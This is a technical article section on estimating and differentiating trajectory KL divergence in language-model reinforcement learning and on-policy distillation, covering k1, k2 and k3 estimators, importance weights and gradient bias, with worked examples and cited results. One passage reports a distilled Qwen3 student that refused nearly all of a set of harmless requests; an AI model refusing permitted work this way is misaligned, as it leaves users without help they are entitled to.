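The log-ratio is ln 5 in every run, so k1 has zero variance and gives the right answer from a single run. The exact sum has the same average but a standard deviation of 1.10 nats. Picking b is evidence for π₀, so its log-ratio is low, and the log-ratio of the next action makes up the difference exactly. The exact sum replaces the low log-ratio of b with an average over first actions but keeps the high KL that follows b, so the two no longer cancel.

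The example doesn't depend on π taking an action with certainty. If π takes the second action with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes an action that π₀ would also take, the standard deviations are 0.47 nats for k1 and 1.06 nats for the exact sum.

To find the general condition, let Lₜ be the log-ratio at step t, Kₜ the exact KL at the state visited then, and eₜ = Lₜ − Kₜ the difference. Given everything before the action at step t, eₜ averages zero. It is therefore uncorrelated with earlier differences and with every exact KL up to step t. But the action can affect later states, so eₜ may be correlated with later exact KLs. Expanding the variance of the sum gives

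Var(Σ Lₜ) = Var(Σ Kₜ) + Σ Var(eₜ) + 2 Σ Cov(eₜ, Kᵤ), with the last sum over all pairs t < u.

The exact sum has a higher variance than k1 when the covariance term is negative and its absolute value exceeds Σ Var(eₜ). In the door example, the covariance term is positive because trying the door has a high log-ratio and leads to states where the policies differ more. The variance of k1 is 118.7 = 74.2 + 12.2 + 32.3 in that example and, apart from rounding, 0 = 1.21 + 1.21 − 2.41 in the counterexample.

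In their appendix proof, Amini and colleagues give each token its own independent copy of the run, apply Jensen's inequality, and then replace the copies with the single original run. This replacement leaves the variance of the sum unchanged only if the covariances between log-ratios at different steps add up to zero, because a single run includes those covariances and independent copies don't. In the counterexample, the variance is 2.41 with the copies and 0 with the single run. In an earlier line, Amini and colleagues also ignore that the copies share the text before each token, which is harmless only if the exact KLs at different steps are uncorrelated.

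The same difficulty appears elsewhere in statistics. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, show that averaging step by step need not reduce the variance of a sum, and derive a lower bound on the reduction in terms of covariances. The problem also arises in Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples a distribution through a chain of dependent draws. *Accelerating MCMC Algorithms* (2018) attributes cases without the usual improvement to correlation along the chain. *Mad Props* (2026) identifies a published variance claim whose reasoning doesn't obviously extend from one term to a sum.

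The exact sum is still unbiased, and the GPT-2 measurements show that it can help in practice. Developers can calculate both estimators from the same runs and see which varies less. They can also combine them. Since Σ eₜ averages zero, k1 − c × Σ eₜ is unbiased for any fixed c. Setting c = 0 gives k1 and c = 1 gives the exact sum, so the best c is at least as good as either. In the door example it is about 2.3 and lowers the standard deviation to 7.3 nats. (Choosing c from the same runs introduces a small bias, which a separate pilot sample avoids.)

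All these methods depend on the sample reaching the states that contribute much of the KL. Suppose π reaches some state in one run out of 1,000 and then differs from π₀ by 2 nats at each of 500 steps. This adds 1 nat to the trajectory KL, but a sample of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never reaching that state.

### Runs from another policy

Sometimes the available runs don't come from π. In language-model training, for example, the rollout policy that writes the answers is never quite the same as the training policy. Let π_old be the policy that produced the runs. Weighting each run by

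W = ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) ]

corrects for the difference. Averaged over runs of π_old, W times the sum of log-ratios is the trajectory KL of π from π₀, as long as π_old can take every action that π can. The exact per-step sum works with the same weights.

Whole-run weights can have an enormous variance. Suppose all the available runs in the door example come from π₀. Runs with at least nine presses contribute about 80% of the trajectory KL, but π₀ produces such a run only once in 14 billion runs. With 1,000 runs of π₀, the weighted estimate is usually below 1 nat, although the true value is 8.65 nats. The standard deviation of the estimate from a single run is about 4 million nats.

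Liu and colleagues study such weights for estimating a policy's reward, and their results carry over if the exact per-step KL replaces the reward. Let c be the KL divergence of π_old from π per step, averaged over the states π_old visits in the long run. Under standard conditions on the process, W shrinks roughly like e^(−cT) in almost every run. With c = 0.01 nats and T = 1,000 tokens, a typical weight is about 1/22,000. The average of W is still always 1, because a few extremely rare answers have very large weights. If the log-ratios are also bounded, the variance of the weighted estimate grows at least exponentially with T once T is large enough.

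For small policy changes, the weights are manageable. If π_old differs from π by 0.0001 nats per token and ln W is roughly normal, the variance of W is about 1.3 for answers of 4,096 tokens and about 3,600 for answers ten times as long.

Actions after step t can't affect the KL at step t, so one can drop their ratios from that term's weight. The estimate is still unbiased, but the weights for late steps are still products of many ratios. Dropping the later ratios can also raise the variance. In a two-step example by Liu and colleagues, it rises from 0.12 to 0.24 because of covariances between the steps.

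Another option is to keep only the ratio for the current action. This avoids the product and its exponential variance, but it corrects only for the choice of action, not for which states π_old visits. The average is then the per-step KL of π over π_old's states. For runs of π₀ in the door example it is 1.76 nats, the same mixed total as before, and more runs reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias. According to Shah and colleagues, training software generally uses per-token weights or none, because whole-answer weights vary too much on long texts.

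*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead weights each state and action by how much more often π reaches it than π_old does. This can avoid the long product when many paths lead to the same state. Liu and colleagues prove that if the ratios are bounded, the variance grows no faster than T². But the ratios are hard to estimate without the transition probabilities. For text, the method offers no advantage even with perfect ratios, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer, so the visitation ratio is again the product of token ratios.

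The conventional estimator in open-source PPO libraries uses whole-answer weights but takes the log-ratio of π_old to π₀ instead of that of π to π₀. Amini and colleagues show that its average is KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π‖π_old). On average, it therefore underestimates trajectory KL by the second term, which measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the answers. They consider the estimator a valid proxy for training because PPO restrains that movement separately.

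With k3, the source of the runs also matters for the correction. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents a function that computes k3 per token, the result is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution in the denominator of r. On tokens from any other source, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither of the two KL divergences, so a plausible positive value is not evidence that the tokens came from the right distribution.

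### Truncated vocabularies

Computing the exact KL at each step requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 100 million probabilities per model, compared with 1,000 for k1 or k3. Amini and colleagues note that generating the answer already involves computing the full distribution at each token, so the extra arithmetic doesn't change how the running time scales. Storing the full distributions does take more memory, however, and Schulman mentions simpler code as a reason to keep only the probability of the sampled token.

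A compromise is to store only the most likely tokens, but the estimate must still account for the rest. Suppose π gives its top token a probability of 0.6 and π₀ gives the same token 0.7. Keeping only that term gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ −0.092 nats, but a KL divergence can't be negative. Rescaling the stored probabilities to sum to 1 gives zero, because only one token is left. A better method is to treat all the other tokens as a single outcome, with probability 0.4 under π and 0.3 under π₀. This adds 0.115 nats, for a total of 0.023. By the data-processing inequality, this total can't exceed the true per-step KL.

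One can also remove the bias by summing the exact terms for the stored tokens and adding the sampled token's log-ratio whenever that token isn't stored. This works because the extra term's average is the missing part of the sum. The estimate can be negative again, but it needs only one more probability per step from each model.

Truncation during sampling causes a different error. Many systems discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest before sampling. The log-ratio should then use the truncated policy's probabilities, because that policy generates the text. If the sampler keeps 95% of the probability at each step and the developer scores the text with the original probabilities, each log-ratio is too low by ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.051 nats. Over 1,000 tokens the error is 51 nats, which can easily make the estimate negative. Even with the correct truncated probabilities, k3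 is biased, because π₀ can still generate the discarded tokens and the average of r therefore falls below 1.

### Reporting per token or per run

Trajectory KL is a total per run, but training software often reports an average per token. Converting this average to a total requires knowing how the software calculated it. Suppose half of a model's answers have 100 tokens, half have 900, and each answer has a summed KL of 5 nats. Dividing the total KL in a large batch by the total number of tokens gives 0.01 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 500 gives the correct 5 nats. If the software first averages within each answer and then across answers, it gives 0.028 nats per token, because the short answers count as much as the long ones. Multiplying that by 500 gives 13.9 nats.

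Average answer length can also change during training. If a model starts adding 500 tokens of routine text where its next-token distributions match the baseline's, its per-token KL falls, but the KL per answer stays the same.

The sum must include the marker that ends an answer, because choosing when to stop is also an action. If the software cuts answers off at a maximum length, the estimate covers only the text up to that point. The KL for the full answers is at least as high as the KL for the shortened ones.

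An estimate also needs a standard error, calculated by treating each run as one observation. In the door example, the standard error of k1 for 100 runs is 1.09 nats. Treating the 1,100 steps as independent would give about 0.44, which is too low because a run that gets inside has high log-ratios at most of its remaining steps. Similarly, a language model's answers to the same prompt are not independent samples for estimating the average over all the prompts that users might send. Even 4,000 answers to one prompt give little information about that average.

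## Differentiating trajectory KL

Training adjusts a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. To keep trajectory KL low, a training algorithm needs the gradient of trajectory KL, the rate at which the divergence changes with each parameter. But differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence can give zero on average, or the gradient of a different divergence.

### Two parts of the gradient

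In the sum over states, each state contributes N(s) × KL(s), where N(s) is the expected number of visits and KL(s) is the per-step KL. A change in π can affect both factors, so by the product rule

∇ trajectory KL = Σₛ N(s) ∇KL(s) + Σₛ KL(s) ∇N(s).

The first sum is the change in per-step KL at the states π visits, and the second is the change in how often π visits them.

In the door example, let x be π's probability of trying the door. Then

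trajectory KL = x ln(x/0.01) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.99) + 0.8x × 17.578.

At x = 0.5, the first two terms have a derivative of ln 50 − ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 4.6, and the last has a derivative of 0.8 × 17.578 ≈ 14.1, so the full derivative is about 18.7. A loss that treats the visited states as fixed includes only the 4.6, roughly a quarter of the full derivative.

Leaving out the second part of the KL gradient can change the policy that training settles on. Suppose again that each press earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.5, so that the best policy tries the door with probability 0.345. Training with the full gradient of the reward but only the first part of the KL gradient still gives the best probability of pressing, 0.451, because presses don't affect later states. At the door, however, the gradient includes the later rewards but not the later KL, so training raises the probability of a try to 0.93.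 Trajectory KL is then 7.1 nats instead of 2.07. The reward minus the penalty, which training was supposed to increase, falls from 0.01 for the untrained baseline to −0.18, while the best policy achieves 0.21.

### Estimating the full gradient

The score of an action is ∇ ln π(a | s), the gradient of its log-probability. The average score over actions drawn from π is zero, because Σ π ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

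Trajectory KL is the sum over trajectories of Pr(τ | π) times the total log-ratio. The product rule again gives two terms. Differentiating the log-ratios gives a sum of scores, which averages zero. Differentiating the probability gives Pr(τ | π) × ∇ ln Pr(τ | π), and the starting and transition probabilities in ln Pr(τ | π) don't depend on the policy's parameters. With Lᵤ for the log-ratio at step u, this leaves

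∇ trajectory KL = E over runs of π of [ (Σₜ scoreₜ) × (Σᵤ Lᵤ) ].

Many of these products average zero too. When π chooses the action at step t, the earlier log-ratios have already happened, so multiplying them by a score that averages zero adds only noise. Dropping them gives the reward-to-go form:

∇ trajectory KL = E over runs of π of [ Σₜ scoreₜ × (Lₜ + Lₜ₊₁ + … + L_{T−1}) ].

Each action's score is multiplied by the sum of log-ratios from that step on. Its product with the current log-ratio Lₜ gives the first part of the gradient, and its products with later log-ratios give the second.

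In the door example, the score with respect to x is 1/x = 2 for a try and −1/(1 − x) = −2 for no try. A run without a try therefore gives 1.37, a failed try gives 7.82, and a successful one gives 42.98 on average. Weighting these by their probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 gives 18.7, as before.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging exactly over the next token at each step, as they do for the value. When they used this version to train GPT-2 on the same film-review task, the reward and KL varied much less across five runs than with sampled log-ratios. They also trained 18 models with each version, using different penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the exact version.

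They state as a theorem that the exact version never has a larger mean squared error, but this too has exceptions. Suppose π picks *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1, while π₀ picks each with probability 0.5. After *a* the policies agree, and after *b* π always takes an action that π₀ takes with probability 0.2135. For the gradient with respect to the log-odds of *a*, the sampled version gives the correct value, 0.059, in every run, while the exact version gives 0.198 after *a* and −1.19 after *b*.

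### Differentiating k1, k2 and k3

Many developers put a KL estimate in the loss, the function that training minimizes, and let software differentiate it. The software treats the sampled actions as fixed data, so the gradient omits how changing the policy changes which actions are sampled. Tang and Munos found this practice in several open-source projects and papers.

The table shows the result for a single step, where L is the log-ratio and r is π₀(a | s)/π(a | s). The last column gives the average derivative with respect to x in the door example, for which the correct value is 18.7.

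| Estimate in the loss | Derivative for the sampled action | Average over π's actions | Door example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = L | score | 0 | 0 |
| k2 = L²/2 | L × score | Gradient of KL(π‖π₀) at that state | 4.6 |
| k3 = L + r − 1 | (1 − r) × score | Gradient of KL(π₀‖π) at that state | 2.0 |

Putting k1 in the loss only adds noise, since scores average zero. However large its coefficient, it doesn't pull the policy towards the baseline.

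For k3, the average of (1 − r) × score is −Σ π r ∇ ln π. Since π × r = π₀, this equals −Σ π₀ ∇ ln π, which is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π). The states still come from π, so k3 combines the per-step KL in the opposite direction with states from the wrong policy. This pairing gave 7.67 nats in the door example. Differentiating k3 at each step also leaves out the change in state visits.

The correction r − 1 in k3 is only meant to reduce noise, but it produces all of k3's average gradient. Multiplying the correction by a coefficient therefore multiplies the average gradient, and so the strength of the penalty, by the same coefficient.

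k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but its per-step gradient is correct. Summing k2 over the steps still gives only the first part of the trajectory gradient. Half the squared log-ratio of the whole trajectory gives both parts, because the derivative of (Σ Lₜ)²/2 is the total log-ratio times the total score.

### Bandits and Llama models

Tang and Munos tested these gradients on single choices among 100 actions, where they could calculate the correct gradient exactly. With k1 in the loss, the KL divergence rose during training, probably because the noise made the parameters drift. With k3 it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient.

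With a reward added, k3 led to a different policy, the one that is optimal under a penalty on KL(π₀‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖π₀). Suppose there are two actions, one with a reward of 1 and a baseline probability of 0.01 and the other with a reward of 0, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The optimal policy takes the rewarded action 99.6% of the time under the intended penalty and 90% of the time under the penalty on KL(π₀‖π).

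They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. For a given KL from the original model, k3 in the loss and the correct per-token gradient gave similar rewards, while k1 in the loss gave the lowest reward. The model stayed close to the original model, and KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π) are nearly equal for small changes.

The differences were larger in on-policy distillation from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion one, where the two models start far apart. Differentiating k3 at each token hardly reduced trajectory KL. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, and the full gradient reduced it faster. Cutting noise helped further, either by using the reward-to-go form or by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other answers to the same prompt. The experiment measured only trajectory KL, so it doesn't show which student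 solved more problems.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can also subtract the KL estimate from the reward. The training algorithm then treats the estimate as a constant and multiplies it by the scores, like any reward. For k1, this gives the full gradient derived above.

Using k3 as a penalty on each sample can push the policy away from the baseline. Take the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with a fair coin as the baseline. The average of k3 is the true KL, 0.368 nats, but its value is 0.14 for heads and 2.39 for tails. An algorithm that penalizes each outcome by its k3 value makes tails even rarer, which moves the coin further from the fair one. The value of k1 is 0.59 for heads and −1.61 for tails, so using k1 as the penalty makes tails more likely and moves the coin towards the fair one.

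Using k3 only in the reward omits a part of the gradient that is exactly the gradient from k3 in the loss. Using k3 in both places therefore gives the full gradient.

Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH competition problems, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
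|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs, including three of the four with Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but lower final accuracy than k1 in the reward |

At β = 0.05, Qwen was more accurate with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences. In a test on Qwen with β = 0.1, using either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using k3 in the loss alone.

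The runs had the same β but not the same divergence from the baseline, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues examined the models' entropy and KL(π₀‖π) and concluded that neither directly explains the difference in accuracy. A KL penalty isn't always useful. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, it did best with no penalty.

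They also trained on answers from older versions of the model, up to 20 updates behind. With these answers, none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient. Even so, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty, but the other two placements did not.

### The case for dropping the future term

On-policy distillation usually keeps only the first part of the gradient. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) derive the reward-to-go form and show that the standard update, which multiplies each token's score by that token's log-ratio, treats the distribution of prefixes as fixed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also classifies this update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the per-token KL but a biased estimate for the trajectory KL.

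In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the same average update by putting k2 in the loss. They list Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the model families trained partly with on-policy distillation.

Distillation has no separate reward to trade off against the KL. If the student can match the teacher at every prefix, both gradients are zero once it does, and the choice between them affects only how training gets there. The bias is therefore easier to accept than in the door example with rewards, where it changed the final policy.

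The main argument for the partial gradient is its lower variance. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that if log-ratios and scores are bounded, the variance is at most of order T² for the partial estimate and T⁴ for the full one. The partial estimate is a sum of T bounded terms, so its size is at most of order T. Each term in the full estimate can contain up to T log-ratios, so the sum can reach order T². Squaring these sizes gives the variance bounds. These are worst cases, and the variance can grow more slowly in practice.

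In the door example, the estimate of the derivative from one run has a standard deviation of 3.2 for the partial version and 20.6 for the full one. But the partial version has a mean of 4.6, while the true derivative is 18.7, so the full version has the smaller mean squared error when the estimates are averaged over three or more runs. Longer runs generally need larger batches before the full version has the smaller error.

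Fu and colleagues also consider a compromise that multiplies each future log-ratio by γ^u, where u is the number of steps ahead. At γ = 0.9 the derivative for the door is 12.8. In their toy experiment, a larger γ generally gave noisier gradients, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target.

Their own method keeps the partial gradient but compares the two models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one. On five mathematics tests, this raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 36.4% to 41.7%. Just ignoring special tokens that the two models write differently raised it from 36.4% to 40.7%, so format differences caused much of the problem with the standard update.

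Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, argue that the full gradient has a problem besides noise. It draws the student to tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher seldom chooses them. This follows from their proof that at each prefix, the full gradient equals the partial gradient for an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability of each token is the original teacher's probability multiplied by e raised to minus the KL that follows that token, then rescaled.

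At the door, this means multiplying π₀'s 0.01 probability of a try by e^(−14.06) and rescaling, which gives a target of about one in 127 million. As long as π keeps pressing the button inside, the full gradient pushes it to try the door far less often than π₀ does. The target returns to 0.01 only once the two policies agree inside. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the full gradient tends to correct late tokens before early ones. They prove that this can make learning exponentially slower on a task of finding a particular leaf in a branching tree.

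Strauss and colleagues found a practical case of this bias in refusals. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with the full gradient, refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Students trained with partial gradients didn't have this problem. Refusals tend to follow a formula, so a student that starts one can probably match the teacher closely for the rest of the answer. They also identified conditions under which the bias may help.

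Dropping the future term doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Zhang and colleagues used the partial gradient with a student and a teacher that end their answers with different markers. Training suppressed the student's marker, but the student almost never sampled the teacher's marker and so never learned it. The student's answers became long and repetitive, but its agreement with the teacher stayed high because the teacher also tends to repeat itself when it continues repetitive text. Giving both models the same marker solved the problem.

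### Results with the future term

Keeping the later log-ratios improved accuracy in some experiments. *β-OPSD* (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of itself, and compared the gradients with and without these terms, using the same target and the same way of generating answers. Including them raised accuracy from 49.44% to 50.56% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 32.78% to 38.33% on the 2025 AIME, and from 13.06% to 16.67% on problems from another competition. With 12 answers to each of 30 problems, the 2024 AIME gain is only 4 answers out of 360, while the 2025 gain is 20.

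*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) found that replacing full credit for later tokens with token-by-token gradients made training noisier and less accurate. The worst-case bounds suggest the opposite about noise, so they can't be used to determine which gradient is noisier for a particular method.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the future term in ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It usually has k3 in the loss, which omits the future term. The paper's method, FRPO, normalizes the rewards and then, for each token, subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. This takes about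 ten extra lines of code and no extra runs of either model.

The order of these steps matters. When Yao and colleagues subtracted the KL from the reward before normalizing, training collapsed for all three models they tried. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so even a tiny penalty causes full-sized updates. Shah and colleagues' algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, which may be why their training was stable with k1 in the reward.

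The table gives the average pass@16 (at least one correct answer among 16) over six mathematics test sets.

| Qwen3 base model | GRPO without KL (%) | GRPO with KL in the loss (%) | FRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4 billion parameters | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30 billion parameters | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO was clearly better only for the largest model. The results also look noisy, since with KL in the loss the 4-billion-parameter model solved 51% of the 2025 AIME problems and the 30-billion-parameter model solved only 22%. FRPO uses k1 where GRPO usually uses k3, so it changes the direction of the per-step KL as well as adding the future term. A comparison with the correct per-token gradient, such as k2 in the loss, would separate the effects of these two changes.
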